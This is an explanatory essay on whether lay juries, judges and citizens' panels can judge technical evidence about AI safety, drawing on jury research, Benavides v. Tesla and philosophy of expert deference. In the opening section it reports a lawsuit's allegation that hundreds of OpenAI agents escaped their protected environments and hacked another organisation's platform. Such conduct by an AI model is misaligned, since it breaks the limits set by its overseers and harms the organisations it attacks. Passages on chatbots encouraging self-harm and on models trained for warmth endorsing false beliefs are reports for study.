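# Can non-expert panels meaningfully judge technical evidence about whether an AI system is safe?

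## What a panel would be asked to judge, and what counts as judging it well

A non-expert panel is a group of people who must reach a verdict on evidence from a field in which they have no training. Juries are the familiar example, and they have long ruled on cases about surgery, bridges and chemicals. AI safety is a newer subject for such panels. The companies that build AI systems, and the outsiders who test them, produce technical evidence about whether a system will cause harm. A panel may have to decide from that evidence whether the system is safe enough, even though its members could not have produced the evidence themselves and cannot check it without relying on someone else's word.

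### Who would do the judging

The bodies that might face this task are civil juries, generalist judges and citizens' panels. A citizens' panel is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations. Judges are included because a law degree does not prepare them to read a machine-learning test. Here, "lay judge" means any one person without training in the field of the evidence, whether a juror or a generalist judge.

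The most far-reaching current example is a lawsuit that four nonprofit organisations filed against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies do not fully understand their own systems and cannot reliably control them. They say that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their protected environments and hacked into another organisation's platform. They also quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance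 of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

The allegation that no reliable method of control exists is a claim about the state of a science, so it is harder to judge than a quotation from a chief executive, which anyone can understand. If the case reaches trial, somebody will have to weigh expert evidence on the allegation.

A judge would decide the case, not a jury. The suit is for an injunction, an order to stop doing something, under California's Unfair Competition Law. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court*, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2020) explained for the California Supreme Court that claims under that statute are "equitable", and judges try equitable claims. California's constitution preserves jury trial for the kinds of civil action that had it in 1850, typically suits for money damages, while requests for a court to forbid something had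 always gone to a judge. The 2020 dispute was about government suits for civil penalties as well as an injunction, and Cantil-Sakauye saw no question to resolve about suits for an injunction alone.

The court preferred judges because the statute is very broadly worded and calls for flexible discretion, tempered by experience of similar business practices. A single judge would therefore decide the question in the San Francisco suit. The court's reasoning does not depend on judges understanding technical evidence better than jurors do.

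Jurors are more likely to hear evidence about AI in suits for damages, and they have already sat in trials over automated products. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three suits against OpenAI in the same San Francisco court on 16 October, alleging negligence in the death of a 15-year-old and in harm to other people's mental health. The families in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) blame ChatGPT for self-harm and suicide. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reviewed thirteen new complaints, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Civil juries traditionally decide negligence claims for money, so some of these cases could reach a jury unless the parties settle or a judge disposes of them first.

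Citizens' panels have so far had an easier task than judging whether an AI system is safe. In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic life, after three sessions in which AI was one topic among many (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, 2026). They did not rule on any particular system. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) wants a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to set the pace at which the most advanced AI develops. Its members could hardly do that without forming a view of how dangerous the systems are.

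### What the evidence looks like

A panel would judge four kinds of evidence. The first is an evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Testers report the result as a score or a rate. For example, they might send a chatbot 500 requests for help making a poison and record that it complied with ten, or 2 percent.

A red-team report describes what testers found when they tried to make a system misbehave. A team might spend two weeks trying to get a bank's chatbot to reveal other customers' addresses, find two ways to do it, and write up both. The report shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to cause them and most customers aren't.

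An interpretability claim is a claim about what a model computes or represents, based on examining its internal workings. Researchers might report that they found a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model is about to state something false, and that the pattern was absent while the model gave medical advice. A lay judge has almost nothing from ordinary life to check such a claim against. Specialists have difficulty with these claims too. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that interpretability techniques rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when people use them incorrectly.

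A safety case pulls such material together. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. It has four components:

- The scope sets out what the model is, who can use it, and how much the developer may improve it before a new safety case is due.
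- The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which the sketch defines as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such a disaster even if it tried. The developer supports this by naming specific dangerous abilities and arguing that the model lacks each one.
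- The evidence includes evaluation results, a report from outside red-teamers, expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities.

Buhl and colleagues offer this safety case as an illustration and do not claim that one like it would be good enough, even for near-term systems. In the process they describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it. A non-expert panel would be the decision-maker, ideally with access to the review.

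By convention in safety cases, a system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. In a civil lawsuit, by contrast, the plaintiff usually has to prove the harm or the danger. Two panels could agree on everything in the same file and still reach opposite verdicts because they started from opposite defaults.

### Three questions inside "is it safe?"

To judge whether an AI system is safe, a panel has to answer three questions: what the tests found, how far the findings apply to real use, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Legal standards tend to combine these questions. For example, a juror in a negligence case must decide whether the company took reasonable care, which usually requires some view on all three.

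Most adults can understand a test result like "ten out of 500", but knowing whether the 500 requests were a fair sample, or what a clean result would have proved, takes technical knowledge. Even if the chatbot had refused all 500, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, it would comply with about 6,000 of a million similar requests. By the same arithmetic, a risk of one in ten million per year is too small to measure directly, so a developer has to argue for a figure like that and the panel has to judge the argument.

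The 0.6 percent also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and technical knowledge matters most in judging that assumption. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave afterwards. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Neither a panel nor an expert could have told the two groups apart from those scores alone, though an expert would know to ask for other evidence. Experts do not yet have a dependable method for predicting real-world behaviour from tests, so two experts who disagree in front of a panel may both be competent and honest.

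Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a different sort of question, because training in computer science doesn't settle how many injuries a useful product may cause or who should bear them. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through their policies and practices, and that some count only "marginal risk", the danger a new model adds to what existing technology already poses. A citizen has as much standing as an engineer to say whether companies should count only marginal risk. But the citizen first needs sound answers about the findings and how far they carry over, in a form that a non-expert can use. Few people have a feel for the difference between a risk of one in ten million and a risk of one in a hundred thousand, although the second is a hundred times the first.

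### What "meaningfully" could mean

People who disagree about whether panels can judge technical safety evidence often have different standards of success in mind. The least demanding is comprehension, which means the panel can restate the evidence correctly. A stricter standard is sensitivity, which is how much a panel's verdict changes with the quality of the evidence. A sensitive panel is less willing to approve a system if its safety tests were badly designed than if they were done well. The third standard is comparative accuracy, which means the panel is right more often than some alternative. That alternative might be chance, deference (accepting an expert's conclusion because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons), or whatever body would otherwise decide.

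An invented case shows how a panel can repeat evidence accurately without being sensitive to its flaws. A hospital wants an AI system that catches dangerous drug combinations. The developer ran it on 1,000 prescriptions, each containing a dangerous combination, and it caught 996. A panel of twelve hears this, can repeat it accurately, and votes nine to three to approve. A second panel hears the same evidence, but is also told that the developer had already used those 1,000 prescriptions, with the answers, to train the system. The score is now close to worthless, because the system may have memorised what to flag. This panel can also repeat everything it heard, and it also votes nine to three to approve. Both panels would pass a comprehension quiz, but their sensitivity to the flaw is zero, because nobody on the second panel grasped why the added fact mattered.

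Now suppose a lawyer tells both panels that experts paid by a developer will say anything, and support drops to four votes out of twelve in each. The panels look more careful than before, but the gap between them is still zero. This is general scepticism, meaning less trust in all experts, whether their evidence is good or bad. It keeps both the badly tested system and the well-tested one out of the hospital.

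A panel can also be sensitive to the evidence and still be less accurate than the alternative, so whether it does well depends on who else might have decided. Imagine twenty such systems, ten of them safe. A panel that weighs the evidence with care approves eight of the safe ones and rejects six of the unsafe ones, so it gets fourteen right, where a coin would average ten. If an independent pharmacist gets seventeen right, the panel would have done better to adopt the pharmacist's conclusions. If the decision would otherwise have gone to the developer's own board, which approves everything and so gets ten right, the panel is a clear improvement.

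A panel's verdict on a real AI system can't be checked against a known right answer. If the panel approves a system and it does no harm for a year, the system may have been safe, or its owners may have been lucky. Researchers who want to measure accuracy therefore have to use questions with known answers and argue that the results transfer to real systems. Comparing the panel's verdict with that of experts is also an uncertain test, because on some questions the experts may be little better able to judge than the panel. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, count "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, as systems increasingly operate beyond what people can judge unaided.

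There are four main positions on who should judge technical evidence and how. Defenders of ordinary panels argue that such panels can judge it well enough if the procedure is good. Advocates of deference reply that non-experts will be right more often if they work out whom to trust and accept that person's conclusion. Others would give questions of fact to a body of experts and the question of acceptable risk to a body that represents the public. The newest proposal, from AI researchers, is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and expose each other's errors, so that a judge who knows less than either can still pick the right answer.

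## The view that ordinary panels can judge technical evidence

In 1901 Learned Hand, later a prominent American judge, asked how jurors could choose between experts whose experience was "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge, and that lack also seems to leave jurors unfit to decide which expert is right. Much of the answer to Hand comes from Valerie Hans, Neil Vidmar, Shari Seidman Diamond and Richard Lempert, who study American juries. They think a juror can reach a sound verdict with far less understanding than the expert has.

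### The case for the jury

Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, argues that jurors need to understand expert testimony only well enough to apply it to the case. Hans borrows an example from Lempert, who looked at a trade secrets trial in which the complex chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. Lempert still thought the verdicts they favoured, with one exception, were "eminently sensible", because a fair outcome did not depend on understanding the evidence as a scientist would. A juror can decide whether somebody took a company's secret information without following the chemical reaction it describes.

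The same could be true of some AI cases. If a company's own testers warned that a chatbot was encouraging self-harm and the company released it anyway, jurors could find the company careless without knowing how the model generates text.

Hans also argues that critics should compare jurors with judges rather than scientists, because a judge would decide the case if a jury did not. Judges have no great advantage in science. Hans cites a study in which only 7.35 percent of federal judges had majored in science or technology, and other research in which judges relied on many of the same mental shortcuts as everyone else.

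This is a fair point for American lawsuits. Lempert (1993) explained in *Civil Juries and Complex Cases* that most federal courts felt bound by the Constitution to give a jury trial to any party who insisted on one in a traditional kind of suit, however complex. But a regulator with technical staff, or the independent reviewer of a safety case, could decide whether to release an AI system, and a jury that did as well as a judge might still do worse than either.

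### What agreement with judges can prove

The best-known field evidence comes from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966). They asked judges who had presided over jury trials to report the jury's verdict and the verdict they would have reached. As Hans reports, judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of criminal trials and the same share of civil trials. In the civil trials where they disagreed, juries did not markedly favor plaintiffs or defendants. Later studies using the same method also found substantial agreement. Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, reviews the wider research and similarly concludes that most judges agree with most verdicts, although technical issues strain some jurors' abilities and jurors sometimes misunderstand the law.

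Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If judges and juries each decided at random, with a 60 percent chance of picking the plaintiff, they would agree in 52 percent of cases. They agreed in 78 percent, so they were very probably responding to the same things in the courtroom. Those things could include the quality of the evidence, but also a likeable plaintiff or a fluent witness.

As Hans acknowledges, a jury's agreement with the judge also doesn't show that the jury is right. Suppose each civil case has one right winner. Whenever judge and jury disagree, one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 22 percent means their accuracy can differ by at most 22 percentage points. We can use this to estimate juries' accuracy only if we know judges' accuracy, and nobody has that figure. If judges are right 90 percent of the time, juries must be right at least 68 percent of the time,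 but if judges are right only 60 percent of the time on highly technical cases, juries could be right anywhere from 38 to 82 percent of the time.

A better argument for this view compares complex trials with simple ones. If jurors often went wrong because they could not follow the evidence, we would expect them to disagree with the judge more often in complex trials. Hans cites three studies, including Kalven and Zeisel's, in which juries and judges disagreed about as often in complex trials as in simple ones. Hans concludes that failure to understand the evidence is not the main cause of disagreement.

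This counts against the idea that judges understand technical evidence that jurors don't, but it is much weaker evidence that both understand it. A judge and a jury who are equally confused by a statistical model may agree only because both defer to the more confident expert. One of the three studies also covered only criminal trials, where the hard questions are seldom about a product's design.

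Hans also reports that the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than any other factor. The researchers measured strength by asking the judges or the jurors how strong the evidence seemed to them, so the finding does not necessarily show that jurors respond to the quality of the evidence. A badly designed safety test that looks impressive would get a high rating. The studies Hans cites for this finding were also of criminal juries.

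A further difficulty is that a verdict gives a single answer to several questions. Jurors decide whom to believe and what happened as well as what the science supports, so a sensible verdict may depend little on the science. In trials over the weedkiller Roundup, plaintiffs said that it had given them non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and the experts on each side flatly disagreed. Some juries found for the plaintiff and others for Monsanto, the manufacturer. These verdicts need not contradict each other, because each plaintiff had a different history. After one plaintiff won, the judge in that trial wrote that "the metaphorical jury is still out" on whether the chemical causes the disease. The jury had done its job by deciding what was more likely than not on the evidence it heard, but its verdict did not settle the scientific question.

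### What Arizona jurors asked the experts

Diamond's research gives more direct evidence of how jurors think. Arizona lets jurors submit written questions for witnesses, and its Supreme Court allowed researchers to film civil trials and jury deliberations in Tucson. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) examines all 829 questions that jurors submitted in fifty of these trials.

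Diamond and colleagues wanted to know whether jurors assess the content of an expert's testimony or rely on peripheral cues, such as a prestigious job. Jurors who relied on such cues should ask experts nothing, or ask about their qualifications. Jurors questioned almost half of the 122 experts who testified in person. Of the 257 questions they asked these experts, only 15 (5.8 percent) were about credentials or experience. In one car-crash case, a juror asked an engineer how anyone could be sure that a man had hit his shoulder without knowing his weight or how he had been sitting. In a malpractice case, a juror asked what else could have caused the damage and why the expert thought those causes less likely.

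These are good questions. The one about the shoulder addresses an assumption in the engineer's analysis, and a specialist might have asked the same thing. The questions are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts overawe jurors. Hans and Vidmar likewise report that jurors "do not appear to rubber stamp expert conclusions", in a passage that the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Snapshot of Justice* quotes in defence of juries.

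The 5.8 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the lawyer who calls an expert normally starts by going through the expert's qualifications, so a juror who relied on them would have little left to ask. The films of the deliberations are better evidence. According to Diamond, whom Hans quotes, jurors did consider credentials but were "actively engaged with the content".

Jurors can engage with expert testimony and still misjudge it. Diamond and colleagues note that the jurors' questions do not prove that they based their verdicts on the answers. The researchers also had no independent measure of which experts were right, so they could not test whether jurors favoured the sounder one. Mock-jury experiments can test this, because researchers can plant a flaw in the testimony and see whether jurors react.

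The sampled trials were also very different from disputes about AI. Twenty-six of the fifty were about motor vehicles, and the median award was $25,500. Diamond and colleagues left out trials that the court expected to last more than twelve days, which would exclude most large product cases. Jurors almost never refused to take part, but lawyers and litigants often did, and only 22 percent of otherwise eligible trials were filmed.

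The subject matter affects what jurors can do with their questions. Almost half of the 829 questions were what Diamond and colleagues call "cross-checking", or comparing a claim with something else the jurors can find out. Jurors asked how heavy a falling machine was, whether the cars had airbags, and how a collision compared with backing into a light pole. In the ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*, Diamond ties cross-checking to the question "who do I trust". It works well for a car accident because most adults know roughly what happens when a car backs into a pole, but far fewer have anything to compare with a finding that a model complied with 2 percent of dangerous requests.

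### Lempert's thirteen complex trials

Hans describes Lempert's study of harder cases, thirteen jury trials that were complex because of their length or subject and in which scholars or journalists had seriously investigated how well the jury coped. They included antitrust suits, a case about junk bonds, an asbestos trial, and a dispute over polluted groundwater with conflicting epidemiological evidence. Lempert rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible, but not the other two.

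Lempert blamed the two poor verdicts mostly on people other than the jurors. In the groundwater case, jurors asked the judge to explain a question on the verdict form and got a confusing reply. They guessed wrong about what the question meant and gave inconsistent answers, and a court threw out the verdict.

In the asbestos case, several plaintiffs had the lung disease asbestosis to different degrees. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies from patient to patient, so the jury awarded damages as though every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest.

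It is fair to blame the defence lawyers for this, but the asbestos case is also a warning about the limits of lay judges working alone. The jurors understood the testimony they heard, but they did not know enough to notice that a fact was missing from it. A doctor on the jury might have asked whether everyone with asbestosis gets worse. Similarly, a panel told that a chatbot refused all 500 dangerous requests may not think to ask who chose the requests. "Good procedure" therefore has to include an opponent with the knowledge and the motive to fill such gaps.

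Eleven defensible verdicts in thirteen trials is also limited evidence. Even if Lempert had drawn the trials at random, two failures in thirteen would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2 to 45 percent. But the sample included only trials that somebody had already found interesting enough to investigate. "Defensible" is also a lenient standard, since Lempert counted verdicts that were close to what a judge would have decided, or that seemed fair and reasonable. The review does show that juries can decide very difficult trials without reaching absurd results. Diamond and Salerno similarly conclude in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases* that jurors usually use reasonable strategies to weigh conflicting evidence, but that those strategies occasionally mislead them.

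### Autopilot before a Miami jury

Juries have now decided several cases about automated products, and *Benavides v. Tesla* is the most closely documented. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. Autopilot is a set of driver aids that steers within the lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver is supposed to stay in control. McGee had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles an hour, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

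Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the technical record before trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). A Daubert motion asks a judge to exclude unreliable expert testimony. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it sounded no alert about any of them and never applied its emergency brakes. In three months of ownership, McGee had set off 23 "strikeouts", in which the system penalises an inattentive driver, and had often got around a strikeout by parking briefly and starting again.

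Two experts for the plaintiffs, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, criticised the design at trial. Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025) lists the three defects that the plaintiffs alleged: Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for, it checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel rather than with a camera, and its automatic braking did not respond to objects outside the car's lane. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted, and that tests of the most advanced cars of that year showed none could have avoided the crash at that speed. The experts had already made concessions on causation. Cummings had accepted before trial that it would be "speculative" to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot.

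The jurors had to decide whether the car's design or warnings were defective and whether that helped cause the crash. Florida law has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The first test suits a jury fairly well, since jurors are consumers themselves and may know more about what consumers expect than an engineer does. Jurors need more technical help to apply the second.

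On 1 August 2025, the jury found the driver mostly responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 percent responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

Some of the evidence supports the defenders' view that jurors need to understand only enough to decide the case. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on along a county road, and anyone can see the problem with that. The two sides also disagreed about much more technical points, such as whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes. Nobody can tell from the 33 percent figure how the jurors resolved that dispute, or which of the three alleged defects they accepted.

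The jurors also heard much about Tesla's behaviour. Michigan Public (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that Tesla had hidden or lost data and video from the seconds before the crash, which Tesla called a mistake. WLRN (2025) noted that trust in the company came up several times, including in closing arguments, when the plaintiffs' lawyer said the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people. The plaintiffs relied heavily on statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Bloom had allowed some of these because they could help show what consumers expected the car to do, which is one legal test of safety, but they could also make jurors dislike the company. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that one juror had to leave several days into the trial after the defence found a tirade against Musk on the juror's social media.

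The jurors do not appear to have explained their reasoning in public, so the accounts of it come from the two sides. In its motion, Tesla blames the missing data, Musk's statements and evidence about other crashes. It also quotes Cummings, who told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of Tesla's "cover up of a lot of the data". Tesla says Bloom had ruled the data evidence irrelevant to punitive damages. If Cummings was right, the jury awarded more than four-fifths of the money for a reason unrelated to whether Autopilot was safe, though it did not necessarily find a defect for the same reason.

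Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026 and said that the evidence "more than supported" it. A judge making that decision asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, so a judge can uphold a verdict while disagreeing with it. The refusal therefore does not count as another case of a judge agreeing with a jury.

Tesla appealed, and the case was pending in the Eleventh Circuit in summer 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award, as Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's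 $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

An earlier jury had cleared Autopilot in the first trial over a death blamed on the system, where Tesla's lawyers attributed the crash to "classic human error" (Fortune, 2023). That verdict and the one in *Benavides* don't prove that juries can tell a good case from a bad one, because jurors could have reached both by asking who deserved sympathy. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in the earlier case had been drinking, and that the victims in *Benavides* were bystanders.

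The cases that went to trial also don't fairly represent the rest, because Tesla has settled many others. In September 2026, shortly before a jury trial, it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire engine with Autopilot on, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

### Judging the company or judging the product

In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health through social media and awarded $6 million. The trial lasted five weeks, according to Herrera (2026) in *The lawyer who beat Meta in a landmark addiction trial*. The jurors did not find Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, said this was because he had caught a well-prepared witness off guard.

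Jurors are entitled to disbelieve a chief executive, and what a company knew about its product is often central to whether it was negligent. Whether the product harmed a particular teenager is a separate question of causation, and Zuckerberg's manner on the witness stand has almost no bearing on it. The jurors may well have considered the two questions separately. But a skilled lawyer can persuade jurors that the company was negligent and hope they then assume it caused the harm, and a verdict of "liable" doesn't show whether they judged causation separately.

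The defenders' argument may apply less well to AI safety. In both trials, someone had already been harmed, and the jurors could judge what a company had said and done, a kind of judgement ordinary people make all the time. In Lempert's trade secrets case, the jurors could be baffled by the chemistry and still reach a sensible verdict because they did not have to settle questions of chemistry. A panel deciding whether a new AI system is safe enough to release may have no victim, accident or misconduct to examine, only test results and experts' arguments about what they mean.

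## The view that non-experts should defer to experts

Learned Hand's paradox is that jurors must choose between experts whose knowledge they lack. The paradox would disappear if jurors could acquire that knowledge during the trial, but Hand did not expect them to. He explained that real expertise takes "a whole course of reading and practical experiment" (quoted in Cheng 2022, *The Consensus Rule*).

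The paradox has two solutions. The experts can teach the jurors enough to decide for themselves, or the jurors can accept the conclusion of whichever expert deserves their trust. Defenders of the jury rely mostly on teaching. Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks trials are far too short for that. He accepts that judging research takes less skill than doing it, but says that learning to judge it surely takes more than ten hours.

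One of Cheng's examples is *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy* (1996). Harry Fozzard, a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago, linked a nicotine patch to the plaintiff's heart attack. The trial court excluded this testimony, and Judge Richard Posner, a former law professor at the same university, upheld the exclusion. Posner criticised Fozzard for failing to account for other possible causes and for relying on animal studies. Cheng finds it "utterly bizarre" that a law professor should correct a professor of medicine on a medical question. But Fozzard was one side's witness, and another eminent cardiologist might have disagreed, in which case jurors who wanted to defer would still need to know which expert to defer to.

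### Brewer's argument that the choice is arbitrary

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that non-experts have no rational basis for choosing between well-matched experts. Dillon, in *Expertise on Trial* (2018), sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A verdict that relies on a scientific fact is legitimate only if the court found that fact in a non-arbitrary way. Nobody would accept a court that flipped a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red, even though the coin would be right about half the time.
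2. Non-experts cannot weigh the scientific reasons that each expert gives, because they don't understand them well enough.
3. They therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether an expert reasons consistently, how the expert comes across, and what credentials the expert has.
4. These signs are not good enough. Few errors of reasoning are obvious to a lay person, and a persuasive manner has no particular connection with being right. Opposing experts often have similar credentials. A non-expert also has to know which institutions' credentials to trust, then whose word to take about those institutions, and so on without end.
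5. So when two sincere experts have roughly equal credentials, a non-expert will on average do no better than a coin at picking the right one. A verdict based on that choice is arbitrary even if it happens to be correct.

Jurors who defer to experts face this problem as much as jurors who judge the science themselves, because they still have to choose which expert to defer to. As a remedy, Brewer proposed giving such decisions to people with both legal authority and scientific training.

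The conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises allow. Suppose one dispute in ten contains an error plain enough for a lay person to spot. A jury that gets those disputes right and guesses at the rest will be right 55 percent of the time. That is a poor rate for decisions about public safety, but it is better than chance, and anything else that helps jurors tell good experts from bad ones would raise it. The second premise also treats understanding as all or nothing. The Tucson juror who questioned the engineer about the shoulder injury had understood the one step that mattered in a technical argument.

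Dillon thinks the endless chain of credentials is manageable in practice, because people can start from well-known universities and journals. Evenly matched credentials are a more serious problem, since both sides in a suit against a large AI company can probably find a professor to testify for them.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts: the arguments they make against each other, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Brewer's list of indirect signs, at least as Dillon presents it, doesn't include agreement, interests or track records.

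An invented dispute over a chatbot that gives medical advice at night can show how much they help. Dr. Reed tested the chatbot for its developer in 2,000 conversations, found four dangerous answers (0.2 percent), and concludes that such answers will be rare. A patients' group has hired Dr. Marsh, who points out that the test conversations lasted two minutes, while worried patients may talk for an hour. Marsh says that chatbots like this one get less careful as a conversation goes on.

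**Arguments.** A panel can confirm from the file that the tests lasted two minutes, but it cannot tell whether a longer conversation makes this chatbot less careful. Goldman suggests that the panel can still learn from how the experts argue. If Marsh answers all of Reed's points and Reed never answers the point about test length, that is some sign that Marsh knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce them. But Reed may have no answer because nobody has run hour-long tests, in which case Marsh doesn't know the result either.

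**Agreement.** Suppose twelve other specialists side with Reed and three with Marsh. Goldman uses simple probability to show that extra experts can add no evidence. Let H be the claim that dangerous answers will be rare. If Reed would assert H 80 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, Reed's assertion multiplies the odds of H by four. A panel that started at even odds should now be 80 percent confident in H. If an equally reliable expert independently reaches the same conclusion, the odds quadruple again and the panel's confidence rises to about 94 percent.

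Now suppose the second expert, Y, has heard the first expert, X. When both assert H, the odds go up by

[P(X asserts H | H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H is false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false)]

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals one, and the panel should stay at 80 percent. This can be true even if Y doesn't follow X blindly. If Y agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, Y still adds nothing if that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

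The panel therefore needs to know how the twelve specialists came to agree with Reed. Their agreement is substantial evidence if they ran their own tests or checked Reed's reasoning for mistakes, but it adds almost nothing if they found the report convincing because Reed wrote it.

**Credentials.** Both experts have doctorates and publications, so Brewer's problem of evenly matched credentials applies. A professional licence might separate them if it tested the relevant skill, but AI testing still has few such qualifications. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the field establish an accreditation programme for AI auditors.

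**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those that drug companies sponsored. The difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since companies may have funded studies of their more promising drugs, but it is a good reason to ask who paid. In the chatbot case, each expert has a client who wants a particular answer, so knowing who paid does little to show which expert to trust.

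Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. In the same way, a panel could compare what Reed and Marsh predicted about earlier chatbots with what happened. It would need each expert's whole record, because an expert who calls every system dangerous will have predicted every failure. Goldman concedes that jurors cannot collect such records themselves, so somebody would have to present them at trial. Track records are also little help in judging claims about very rare disasters, because a year without one is likely whichever expert is right.

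### When experts share employers, funding and methods

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products, and that developers often substantially influence the deeper ones. The people who know most about a system are therefore likely to work for the developer or depend on the developer for access.

This weakens evidence from agreement the most. If all twelve of Reed's supporters use the same set of two-minute tests, they will all miss a danger that appears after an hour, and they would have agreed with Reed whether or not the danger was there. Credentials also become weaker evidence, because the people who award them learned the same methods. A panel should still consider experts' interests, but it can't use them to choose between experts if every available expert has the same interest. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a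 whole field than about one expert's fee, because a novice can hardly detect a shared bias. Researchers might, for instance, habitually overstate their findings to protect the field's funding.

Argument is more robust, provided that someone outside the shared approach sees the data and is heard. One person like Marsh can point out that the tests were short even if twelve colleagues never thought of it. Track records are the most robust because the chatbot's failures in use don't depend on what experts believe about it, but a track record only exists after patients have used the chatbot.

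### Anderson's public criteria

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argued that ordinary people with internet access can usually work out which scientists to trust. They can look up whether someone has a doctorate in the right field and still does research in it. They can check for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or a history of misleading statements, and for signs of irresponsibility, such as repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. They can also use surveys and the reports of scientific academies to find out whether specialists agree. Anderson's main example was climate change, where all of these criteria favour the same side.

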